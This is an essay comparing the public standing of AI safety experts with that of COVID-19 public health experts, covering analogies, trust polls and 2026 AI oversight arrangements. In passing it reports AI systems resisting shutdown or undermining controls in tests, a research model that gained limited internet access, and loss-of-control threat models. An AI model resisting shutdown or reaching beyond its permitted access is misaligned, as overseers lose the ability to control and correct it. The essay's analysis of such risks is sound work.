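# How the situation of AI safety experts differs from that of COVID-19 public health experts

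## The two groups of experts and why people compare them

AI safety experts study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. Some warn that the harm could amount to a global catastrophe. People who hear that warning often think of the COVID-19 pandemic, the last time experts addressed the whole world about a common danger, and judge AI safety experts partly by how they remember the public health experts.

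The memory of the pandemic matters because hardly anyone outside either field can check the experts' arguments. Outsiders can only defer, which means believing something because an expert says so. They have few precedents for deciding how far to defer about AI, and the pandemic is the most recent. Whether it is a good precedent depends on how similar the two groups of experts and their situations are.

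### Who the experts are

The public health experts in this comparison are the epidemiologists, physicians and officials who advised or spoke for governments and health agencies during COVID-19. In the United States the best known was Anthony Fauci, a government infectious disease specialist who became the public face of federal advice. Governments asked these experts how the virus spread, whether masks slowed it, whom to test, when to close schools and businesses, and later who should get a vaccine first, and needed answers faster than research could supply them. *The experts were wrong on COVID*, a post on the politics blog Outside the Beltway, fairly describes how policymakers facing a new virus relied mostly on public health professionals, who made educated guesses from very little information and revised them as they learned.

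Public health experts had earlier work on pandemics to draw on when COVID-19 arrived. *Experts shmexperts*, an April 2020 post on the blog Windows on Theory, quotes a 2019 Johns Hopkins report that identified respiratory spread as the route with the greatest pandemic risk and mentioned coronaviruses by name. People were already arguing about whether to trust the experts when the post appeared. The columnist Ross Douthat had written that until mid-March people did better to trust "the alarmists of anonymous Twitter" than official pronouncements. The post sets out to test his claim by comparing how experts and contrarians on Twitter had responded as the news came in.

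AI safety experts are a more scattered group. They work in frontier AI companies (those developing the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), nonprofits, universities and government institutes. They also worry about different things. Many study fairly ordinary dangers, such as criminals using AI to break into computers. The comparison with a pandemic comes from a graver claim, that people could lose control of AI.

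The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for governments, defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two ways this could happen. An AI system might actively undermine the measures meant to control it, to pursue its own goals. Or people might passively cede control as AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence that nobody can easily take back.

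The experts themselves disagree about how likely any of this is. Some find such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention because the result could be as bad as human extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them. Researchers have seen today's systems resist shutdown or undermine controls in certain test scenarios, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats such work as evidence about component capabilities. These tests do not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

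The *International AI Safety Report* is probably the closest thing the field has to an official statement of expert opinion. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the more than 100 experts who guided it, according to *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary by the civil society project CADE. Yet the report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry notes in *International AI safety report 2026* (updated 2026), whereas public health advisers were expected to make them during the pandemic.

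### One comparison, opposite conclusions

Public argument about AI and COVID-19 tends to conflate AI safety experts, AI researchers in general, and people who run AI businesses. Matt Shumer (2026), who heads an AI start-up and is not a safety researcher, compared AI to Covid in a viral February essay, *Something big is happening in AI*. He asked readers to think back to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed to have spent too long in a strange corner of the internet. About three weeks later, the world had changed. Shumer thinks AI is now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid.

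Shumer's account of February 2020 shows only that a warning can sound mad and still be true. Many false warnings also sound mad, and outsiders can't easily tell the two kinds apart, so he needs some further reason to think his own is true. He offers his experience at work, where he describes to an AI an app he wants built, leaves his computer for four hours, and returns to find the app finished and usually perfect. This deserves some weight because he has seen it happen. But it bears on jobs, which take up most of the essay, and hardly at all on whether anyone could lose control of an AI system.

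In *AI Is Not Covid*, a column for the technology show TBPN, John Coogan objected to the mathematics of the comparison. Infections follow a logistic curve: if *I* people in a population of *N* have caught the virus, new infections arrive at a rate proportional to *I*(1 − *I*/*N*). Growth is nearly exponential while *I* is tiny, but the curve flattens as *I* approaches *N*. Coogan allows that AI has much more room to grow, since it uses less than 1% of the energy humanity produces, but he expects people to experience it as a series of S-shaped curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust. He also expects AI to affect some people more than others. Anyone could catch COVID-19, whereas patients will still want a human surgeon to operate on them. A commenter on the column called AI "reverse COVID", because people who work face to face have the least to worry about.

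Coogan may well be right about the shape of the curve, but that weakens Shumer's point less than it seems to, because the start of a logistic curve looks the same as an exponential one, and February 2020 was at the start. The unevenness is a better objection because it undercuts the advice that everyone should act at once.

Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier (2026) replied to Shumer in *Something big is happening in AI*, a headline almost the same as his. They argue that an essay that opens with a pandemic that killed millions is bound to frighten people, and that frightened people press legislators to clamp down. AI, they say, "isn't a storm or an epidemic" to wait out, but something people direct and build things with. They add that the protective behaviour of 2020 was badly calibrated even for a pandemic. Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Shumer, whose main practical advice is to pay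 for a good model and spend an hour a day experimenting with it. But they have found a real difference between the cases, which is that slowing down AI also means forgoing whatever good it would have done. A virus benefits nobody, so in 2020 the only harms to weigh against suppressing it were those of the response itself.

In September 2026, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic issued public warnings (reported in Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point*, *Time*, 2026), the comparison returned with the opposite lesson, that COVID-19 should be remembered for the panic. Michael Lind's *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026), subtitled "Rushed regulation is bad regulation", argues that existing laws, with modifications, can deal with the threats from AI. Lind distrusts both self-regulation by the industry and a comprehensive new law because he thinks the supporters of each treat AI as a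 single technology, rather than a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, communications and defence. He presents Donald Trump and Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as unlikely allies in this view. But the post he quotes from Khan supports him only in part, because she wants enforcers to use the laws they have but also says that they "can and must" pursue new efforts alongside.

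Lind's case for existing law does not depend on what happened in 2020. Gary Bauer relies much more on the pandemic. In The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026), he asked whether the panic over AI is "this election year's COVID", meaning a scare that Democrats exploit to win votes. The column also makes unfounded claims about the origin of the virus and about election cheating, and it gives no evidence about what AI systems can do. It is useful here because it shows how far the comparison has spread into party politics.

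Others include the pandemic in a longer list of false alarms. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, groups fear of AI with the famines and overpopulation predicted in the 1960s and 1970s. It also cites a pundit who predicted in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, whereas COVID-19 killed 7 million over three years. This is a strange example of a false alarm. Seven million is roughly the number of reported deaths, and estimates of excess deaths are well above it. Even if the pundit got the number wrong, he was warning of a deadly pandemic shortly before one arrived, and a government that believed him would have been better prepared than most.

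A different group of writers blames the experts and regulators. The Spectator Australia's *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026) cites the pandemic, the financial crisis and radical Islam as reasons to doubt that the "expert class" should oversee AI. *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, published by the Brownstone Institute, which grew out of opposition to pandemic restrictions, argues that Covid gives little reason to expect regulators to resist politics and the steady expansion of their own powers. Both arguments are about who should hold power over AI, so a reader could accept them and still believe that AI is dangerous.

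The economist Tyler Cowen made the most careful argument of this kind early on, in a May 2023 Bloomberg column. The Mercatus Center's *AI Experts Aren’t Always Right About AI* preserves the column's original title and opening. Cowen wrote that America botched testing, kept schools closed too long, vaccinated too slowly and did needless economic damage, and that public health experts often had the dominant voice throughout. In his account, their training taught them to put public safety first, but the decisions reached well beyond public health. Fauci himself had said, "I'm not an economist." Cowen does not accuse the experts of incompetence in their own subject.

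Cowen then applies the point to AI in the full text, which the Star Tribune reprinted. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of the neural network methods behind today's systems, had left Google and begun to warn about them. Cowen grants Hinton's expertise but asks who is an expert on how multiple AI systems would check and balance one another, as human institutions do. That would take social science as well as computer science. His historical example is Albert Einstein, who in 1939 urged Franklin Roosevelt to build nuclear weapons and by 1954 regretted it. In an excerpt on his blog Marginal Revolution, *Who are the real AI experts?* (2023), Cowen adds that national security specialists deal with serious risks all the time and that he had not seen large numbers of them resign to sound the alarm about AI.

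This argument holds up better than the talk of panic, because Cowen says which feature of the pandemic produced the bad result: specialists spoke with authority on questions wider than their specialty. AI researchers can do the same. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026) applied a similar test to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and who warned on television that humanity might not survive five years. Marcus thought Coxon could testify to what his colleagues believed, but that some of what he said lay outside his expertise. Still, if computer scientists are not experts on the wider effects of AI, it does not follow that economists are. Cowen half concedes this when he admits that his own confidence rests on prior beliefs, chiefly that decentralised societies are robust. Lowering trust in the people giving a warning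 makes the listener less sure, but it does not show that the danger is small.

### The first debate, in 2020

AI safety researchers were drawing lessons from the pandemic while it was still under way, mostly about governments. In 2020 one of them, Victoria Krakovna, considered what COVID-19 implied for a slow "takeoff", the gradual development of advanced AI. She used a definition from Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Many people find a slow takeoff less alarming than a sudden one because it should leave time to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem.

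Krakovna pointed out that all of that had been present in the pandemic. Countries had been through SARS, an earlier coronavirus epidemic, but failed to apply its lessons to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western governments had at least a month's notice from China to buy protective equipment and build up testing, but most did not use it. As late as March 2020, people were still calling the virus "overblown" and "just like the flu". She concluded that unless institutions improved, it was not clear that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one.

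The replies listed differences between the two cases that weaken conclusions drawn from one about the other. A researcher who summarised the post for a newsletter offered three. The pandemic created many new problems at once, whereas he expected the underlying causes of AI misbehaviour not to change much as systems grew stronger. Most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for AI if the decisions stretched over years. Developers can prevent a dangerous AI system from ever being released, whereas new diseases appear regardless of what people want.

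Other readers pushed back. One answered that the worst failures of 2020 were on problems everyone already understood: regulators hampered the expansion of testing, hospitals were slow to start reusing scarce equipment, and governments delayed lockdowns for weeks when simple arithmetic showed they shouldn't wait. The researcher agreed that this weakened the first of his three points but kept the other two. Krakovna answered the third, noting that better laboratory security and less contact with wild animals do prevent some outbreaks. Another reader thought the comparison fit *fast* takeoff better, since the virus came out of nowhere and the effects of AI would be as visible as cars on a street. The reply was that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had come before the virus. One reader predicted that AI risk would become politicised, as the pandemic had. Bauer's column appeared six years later.

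A later forum post, *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, looked back over the entire pandemic and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It argued that crises usually end somewhere between the best and worst outcomes, so people should discount both extremes. It also argued that the field of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) attracts people who already believe the worst. A commenter objected that the middle outcome and the worst one might be the same. By this point people had used the same three years of history to justify alarm, calm, contempt for governments and suspicion of the alarmed.

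### How an analogy fails

When people draw so many lessons from one event, the problem is usually how they are using it. People who argue from analogy reason roughly that if one case had some feature and ended in some result, we should expect the same result in a second case with that feature. This reasoning fails when something else caused the first result and is missing from the second case. In early 2020, for example, the people who took the virus seriously could watch cases double in one country after another. If that is why they turned out to be right, another warning is no more likely to be right just because it sounds as strange as theirs did.

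Whether a difference between the two groups weakens a comparison depends on the point the comparison is meant to support, so counting similarities and differences can't show whether the comparison is useful. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, another forum post, comes close to making such a count. David, who wrote it, notes that pathogens attack bodies, which medicine increasingly understands, while AI could do damage through computers, infrastructure, politics and much else. Disease control has established rules and agencies that receive reports, and at the time of writing he saw nothing comparable for AI. He judges the differences "much more compelling" than the similarities. A commenter named Steve replied that this verdict has no meaning on its own. As an example, he said that he and David are extremely similar if the subject is cardiovascular physiology but probably quite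 different if it is films.

Steve seems right about this, and David's own examples support Steve's view. David doesn't object to saying that AI progress is exponential and that COVID-19 showed the need to intervene early. He strongly opposes the claim that AI needs the same kind of regulation as pathogens. Both claims compare AI to the pandemic, but each requires the two to be alike in a different way.

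### What an outsider can go on

For the comparison to help us decide whom to believe, the two groups must match in the features that make an expert worth believing. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably choose between rival experts without becoming an expert. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from additional experts, appraisals by people who judge expertise (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases on the question, and their track records. A novice who cannot check the arguments can still notice if one expert keeps answering the other's points and gets no answer back. Goldman warns against simply counting the experts who agree, since followers who believe whatever their guru believes add no evidence that the guru is right.

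Goldman was answering the philosopher John Hardwig, who had called a layperson's reliance on experts necessarily "blind". Goldman argued that a listener who lacks the expert's reasons can still have reasons of her own for thinking that the expert's are good. He also distinguished two senses of the word "expert". In the strong sense, an expert holds many true beliefs about the main questions of a field and knows how to apply them to new ones. In the weaker sense, an expert only needs to know the existing evidence and what the leading people in the field make of it. AI safety experts can show that they meet the weaker standard, but nobody can yet show that they meet the strong one on the question of whether advanced AI will escape human control.

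Four differences between the two groups affect how much an outsider can learn about AI from these sources. One is official authority. Public health experts advised or spoke for bodies that could close schools, so it was hard to separate believing the experts from obeying the government. By contrast, AI safety experts could at first do little more than try to persuade people.

The two groups also differ in outcome data, meaning observations of the harm itself. Within weeks, people could begin to check COVID-19 forecasts against deaths. No one has such data on an AI catastrophe, which limits what a track record can prove. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Rutger Bregman (2026) urges readers to trust the people who have predicted AI progress well for ten years over the sceptics who have predicted it badly. He cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who predicted in 2021 that AI agents would be browsing the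 web by 2026. That record is impressive, but it is for predicting what AI would be able to do, whereas the warning is about what happens after AI gains those abilities.

AI safety experts also started out as a minority, warning a profession that mostly did not share their fears. People may have joined the field because they already held its central belief, which would make agreement among them weaker evidence that the belief is true.

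The last difference is that many AI safety experts work for the companies whose products they call dangerous, or depend on that industry for funding. Critics suspect them of using their warnings to advertise the products or to get rules that would shut out competitors. Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that experts with no tie to the big companies are just as worried, and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

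## Official authority and what it does to trust

When an epidemiologist tells a newspaper that closing bars would slow a virus, readers can stay away from bars, ignore her, or wait for another epidemiologist to check her work. Once a government turns the same advice into an order, bar owners lose their income whether or not they believe her. Governments in many countries did something like this with public health experts' advice in 2020, which makes those experts' standing with the public hard to compare with that of experts who only give warnings.

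### From advice to orders

When an official order based on an epidemiologist's advice empties a bar, the owner has a reason to resent her that has little to do with whether she was right. If she was right, he can see his lost business but not the illnesses the order prevented. If she was wrong, he lost income because of her mistake, whereas an error in a journal article would have cost him nothing. Politicians make this worse, because the easiest way to defend an unpopular order is to say that the scientists asked for it.

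In Britain, the government's scientific advisers had no legal power to impose restrictions themselves. In *Should I Do as I'm Told?*, the philosopher Matthew Bennett (2020) describes how the prime minister gave press conferences from 12 March 2020 flanked by the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, and the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance. The government wanted to show that it was "following the science". Two weeks later the health secretary, Matt Hancock, used a 1984 public health law to forbid anyone in England to leave home without a "reasonable excuse". Police could fine a first offender £60, and the fine doubled with each further offence up to £960. Parliament voted on the rules only afterwards. Anyone who had watched Whitty stand beside the prime minister could still reasonably have thought that the order was partly his.

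In the United States, the federal agency that gave public health advice sometimes issued orders too. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) banned landlords from evicting many of the tenants who could not pay their rent. The CDC reasoned that people who lose their homes move in with relatives or into shelters, where the virus spreads. Landlords who broke the ban risked a fine and up to a year in jail. The CDC relied on a 1944 law that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination, and in August 2021 the Supreme Court let evictions resume because that law almost certainly didn't authorize the ban. The Court did not have to decide whether evictions spread the virus. But landlords who had gone months without rent now knew that the country's leading disease experts had probably exceeded the law at their expense, and few people in that position would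 keep this from affecting their opinion of the epidemiology.

Authority also affects how much a listener can learn from what an expert says. An official who needs people to stay at home has a reason to choose the words most likely to keep them there. A warning's strength as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. An official who wants compliance might sound much the same whether the danger is grave or moderate, which lowers the ratio.

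But holding office also helps experts to be right. The CDC received reports from hospitals and laboratories that no blogger could get, and its officials knew they would have to answer for mistakes. Their power therefore gave people more reason to think public health experts were well informed, though less reason to think they were frank.

### Believing experts and doing what they advise

Bennett argues that following an expert's recommendation takes a more demanding kind of trust than believing what an expert says. Informational trust (he calls it epistemic trust) is believing what an expert says. Recommendation trust is doing what an expert advises because the expert advises it.

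He starts his account of informational trust from a principle of John Hardwig's, the philosopher Goldman was answering. If A has good reasons to believe that B has good reasons to believe something, then A has good reasons to believe it too. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) has a 20% chance of saving someone whose heart stops outside hospital. If the patient has good reason to think the doctor competent, informed and sincere, she has good reason to believe the figure.

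Bennett then applies the same principle to actions, where it fails. Suppose the doctor also recommends that the patient sign a form refusing CPR, because he has seen too many people survive it for only a few days, in severe pain and with broken ribs. His reasons may be good, and she may be right to think him competent and sincere. But if she believes that medicine should preserve life no matter what, his reasons don't give her a reason to sign. To have good reason to sign, she also needs good reason to believe that signing is in her interest. Bennett uses "interest" broadly, to cover both what she wants and what would be good for her whether or not she wants it.

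Experts had trouble meeting this extra condition in 2020. Closing the bars did little direct good for a healthy barman of 25, who was in little danger from the virus and lost his wages. An expert could still say the closure served the barman's interests if he cared enough about other people's grandparents, but the expert had no way of knowing how much the barman cared or what he would give up. Cowen's complaint that public health experts learn to put public safety first is about recommendation trust. Someone could accept every number Fauci gave and still think he was weighing them by values most people don't share.

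The orders issued in 2020 needed recommendation trust even though they had the force of law. Bennett distinguishes obeying the law from following a recommendation, and he points out that people who comply because they fear the government aren't trusting anyone. But the police couldn't monitor every household, so most compliance had to be voluntary. They could punish the few who refused only because most of the public supported it.

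A survey from the first days of the shutdowns suggests a gap between two kinds of trust, believing an agency's information and acting on it. KFF (2020), a health policy research organisation, telephoned 1,216 American adults between 11 and 15 March 2020. It found that 90% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats trusted the CDC to provide reliable information on the coronavirus. Yet only 53% of Republicans, against about 80% of Democrats, had taken at least one precaution, such as cancelling a trip or stocking up on food. Some of the difference in precautions may reflect where people lived, since the virus hit several large, mostly Democratic cities early. The CDC had also not told everyone to take every precaution on KFF's list.

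### What the polls measured

The common claim that the pandemic destroyed trust in experts rests on polls that asked about different things. In March 2020, 85% of adults told KFF that they trusted the CDC a great deal or a fair amount for information on the coronavirus. When KFF (2026) surveyed 1,426 adults between 13 and 20 January 2026, mostly online, 47% said the same about information on vaccines. KFF's president, Drew Altman, compared the two figures in a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes* (2026), and blamed "the wars over COVID, science, and vaccines". The fall is too large to be explained by wording alone, but the comparison is imprecise because someone might trust an agency to describe an outbreak and distrust it on which vaccines a child needs.

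*One Year In* (2026), by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, reports a survey of 2,205 adults conducted between 19 March and 1 April 2026. Of these adults, 50% trusted the CDC's health recommendations, down from 77% of 3,343 adults in spring 2025. Only 12% trusted them "a great deal". The school's announcement of the results, *Poll* (2026), adds that the overall figure had hovered around 75% from 2022 to 2025. By this measure, trust did not collapse in the years just after the worst of the pandemic.

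Gallup has a longer series, with results less favorable to the CDC. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents rated the job the agency was doing as excellent or good in 2019. This fell to 40% in 2021, stayed there until 2024, and reached 26% in September 2026, when Gallup asked about 600 people. The Gallup and Harvard results for the years up to 2025 differ widely, but both could be right. A person can think that an agency did a mediocre job and still take the vaccine it recommends, and Harvard's total includes everyone who trusts the CDC only "somewhat".

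*Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports Pew Research Center surveys about scientists rather than an agency. Pew asks how much confidence Americans have in scientists to act in the best interests of the public, which comes close to Bennett's extra condition. The share with at least a fair amount of confidence was 87% in April 2020, 73% in October 2023 and 77% in October 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,111 adults. Scientists did lose trust, but much less than the CDC did.

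The same surveys look quite different when split by party:

| Survey and question | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF: trust the CDC for reliable information (on coronavirus in March 2020, on vaccines in January 2026) | 85% → 47% | 90% → 43% | 85% → 55% |
| Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health: trust the CDC's health recommendations (spring 2025, spring 2026) | 77% → 50% | 63% → 67% | 92% → 34% |
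| Gallup, from Adkins: rate the CDC's work excellent or good (2024, 2026) | 40% → 26% | 19% → 32% | 65% → 20% |
| Kennedy and Kikuchi: confident that scientists act in the public's interest (April 2020, October 2025) | 87% → 77% | 85% → 65% | 91% → 90% |

### Expert failures or party politics

People who think the experts are to blame for the decline can cite its timing. Among Republicans, Gallup's rating of the CDC fell from 70% in 2019 to 16% in 2021, as the failures Cowen lists accumulated. The agency's overall rating had also dropped earlier, from 60% in 2013 to 50% in 2014, the year two nurses caught Ebola in a Dallas hospital, but it recovered to 66% by 2017. Perhaps people rate the CDC lower when an outbreak goes badly and forgive it later, though one dip is weak evidence.

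Botched tests and shifting advice do not by themselves explain the loss of trust, because Democrats lived through the same failures and their confidence in scientists hardly changed. Kennedy and Kikuchi report that it stayed near 90% between April 2020 and December 2021, while Republicans' confidence fell by 22 points.

That doesn't fully clear the experts, because Republicans and Democrats may have judged the same decisions by different values. Parents who thought schools should reopen could feel that the experts had failed them even where the experts had their facts right. Perhaps people first lost trust in the experts' recommendations, and those who disliked the advice then began to doubt the facts behind it. The surveys can't establish that order, but it would help explain how an agency that nine in ten Republicans believed in March 2020 lost the trust of most of them within about a year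 and a half.

The more recent fall is easier to explain. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary in 2025, overhauled the CDC's leadership and narrowed its routine vaccine recommendations. Over roughly the following year, trust in the CDC's recommendations fell by 58 points among Democrats. The obvious reading is that they stopped trusting the agency because of who was running it, rather than because they had come to doubt epidemiologists' expertise. In October 2025, when Democrats' opinion of the CDC had already plunged, 90% of them still had confidence in scientists. Pew asked about scientists in general, so this doesn't settle what Democrats thought of public health experts in particular.

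Party loyalty can't fully explain the decline in trust. Independents' trust in the CDC's recommendations fell from 77% to 47%, and trust in state health departments, which the health secretary does not run, fell from 80% to 66%. Republicans' trust in the CDC did not fully recover when their own party took over the agency. Gallup puts it at 32%, less than half its level before the pandemic. Politics probably explains most of the change since 2025, but the effect of something that happened in 2020 and 2021 has lasted through the change in leadership.

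Holding an office is evidence of expertise only as long as whoever appoints people to it selects for expertise, so "trust the CDC" and "trust the epidemiologists" were never quite the same advice. Bennett ended his 2020 paper with the related worry that once experts and politicians make policy together, the authority of the science comes to depend on how much people trust the politics.

### What AI safety experts can test, advise on and stop

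AI safety experts began without official authority, so nobody had to obey them. A reader who thought their warnings absurd could ignore them and had nothing to resent. The experts also faced fewer consequences for mistakes. If an official closes the schools and turns out to be wrong, parents will want her dismissed, whereas an essayist whose prediction fails can keep publishing.

By December 2026 this has partly changed, more for some powers than for others. Some AI safety experts can test a model, some advise governments about it, and a few can help to stop it, but having one of these powers doesn't bring the others.

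The UK AI Security Institute mostly tests AI models. The British government set it up in 2023 without statutory powers, so it examines the models that companies agree to share. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had broken into its most difficult simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and left the network undefended, but the result is still serious. OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the institute, like a laboratory that can confirm an outbreak but can't close a school, could not have made the company withdraw it.

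In the United States it is harder to say who has which power, because the government has not published its rules for testing AI models. A June executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The National Security Agency, a spy agency, has a key role in the testing (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not released it by September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

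The framework's text was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. This need not contradict the claim that it is voluntary, since a company may be legally free to refuse but not dare to, given how many other things it wants from the government. Landlords could read the CDC's published eviction ban, sue and win, but outsiders can't do the same with a framework they haven't seen. The secrecy also matters for trust because someone who hears that a model passed the government's tests doesn't know what those tests were.

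The American counterpart of the British institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department. By November its staff were reporting to the White House, it had no permanent leader and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI's staff may be as able as ever, but Democrats who stopped trusting the CDC didn't need to doubt its scientists' ability either. While CAISI publishes nothing and answers to political staff, its silence about a model shouldn't reassure anyone that the model is safe.

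The White House has also obtained promises from the companies. In September, six of them signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which provides for independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December, each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The promises remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. They will allow more AI safety experts to test models, but as employees or contractors of the companies.

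The European Union's AI Office comes closest to the position of the CDC in 2020. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission, acting through the office, to demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and restrict the model or order it off the market. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the office if it suspects that a model poses a risk across the Union, but the panel can't take action against the model. Its relationship to the Commission is roughly that of Whitty to Hancock. If the Commission withdraws a popular model on the panel's warning, the scientists can expect some of the blame.

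Other experts can only advise, and the *International AI Safety Report* doesn't even recommend policies. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI with 40 members, who must disclose conflicts of interest, and asked it for reports that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe any. This puts these experts in a weak position to prevent a catastrophe, but it is quite good for informational trust, because they have no orders to defend and so less reason to adjust their findings to what people will obey.

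American legislators have proposed to go much further than any of this, so far without result. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals for frontier AI as they stood on 4 December. None of the three is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

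The three proposals differ over who tests models and how much they require of developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave the testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Under it, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models even before internal use. CAISI could also impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which might amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

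The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary, a politician, block an AI release. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Experts would supply the test results and the secretary would sign the order, much as experts advised and ministers decided in England in March 2020.

For now, the clearest cases of anyone stopping a frontier model come from inside a company. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that OpenAI was pausing some of its training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety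 chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

No health adviser in 2020 could have stopped the virus at its source like this. It also burdened hardly anyone outside OpenAI. Customers waited longer for a model they had never used, while the company left computers idle and lost a release. Because nobody's school or business closed, the public had no reason to turn against the people who ran the tests. But this power lasts only as long as the company's executives are willing to listen, and outsiders learn about it mostly from the company.

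If governments take over the power to stop models, more people will bear the losses. A firm might lose overnight a model it had built its business on, and a patient might wait longer for a drug that the model was helping to find. They will see what they lost, but the experts who recommended stopping the model will have to defend the order by arguing that it prevented a disaster.

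## Outcome data and the correction of errors

Outcome data help outsiders decide which experts to believe and let experts learn from their own mistakes. No such data exist for an AI catastrophe, so AI safety experts and the people judging them have to rely on other evidence.

### When experience makes experts reliable

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often confident judgments are wrong, while Klein admired professionals such as the nurses in a newborn intensive care unit who could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back, though at first they couldn't explain how.

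They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that signs the expert can notice are reliably connected to what happens next. The expert must also have had a chance to learn those signs through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". The nurses had both. Stock traders lack a regular environment, because if any public sign predicted the price of a share, the price would already reflect it. People who forecast politics many years ahead also lack one. In a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts made such forecasts no better than untrained newspaper readers did, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible.

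Feedback can also mislead. In one story, an early twentieth-century physician often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

An expert can meet these conditions for some tasks and fail them for others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. An auditor may be good at judging unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing fraud. Kahneman and Klein think most expertise is like this, and that neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily tell where the skill ends. The expert's confidence is little help in telling, since a bad intuition can feel as certain as a good one.

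These are conditions for trusting intuition, and they also matter for AI safety experts, who mostly offer arguments. A sound argument needs no track record, but outsiders can't check whether these arguments are sound, and some of the steps rest on judgment. Nobody has had practice at predicting how a machine more capable than its makers would behave.

### The fatality rate of COVID-19

Epidemiologists in early 2020 were better placed than AI safety experts are, because epidemics are regular enough that people who had studied earlier ones knew what to measure. But the virus was new, and the early data on its outcomes were poor.

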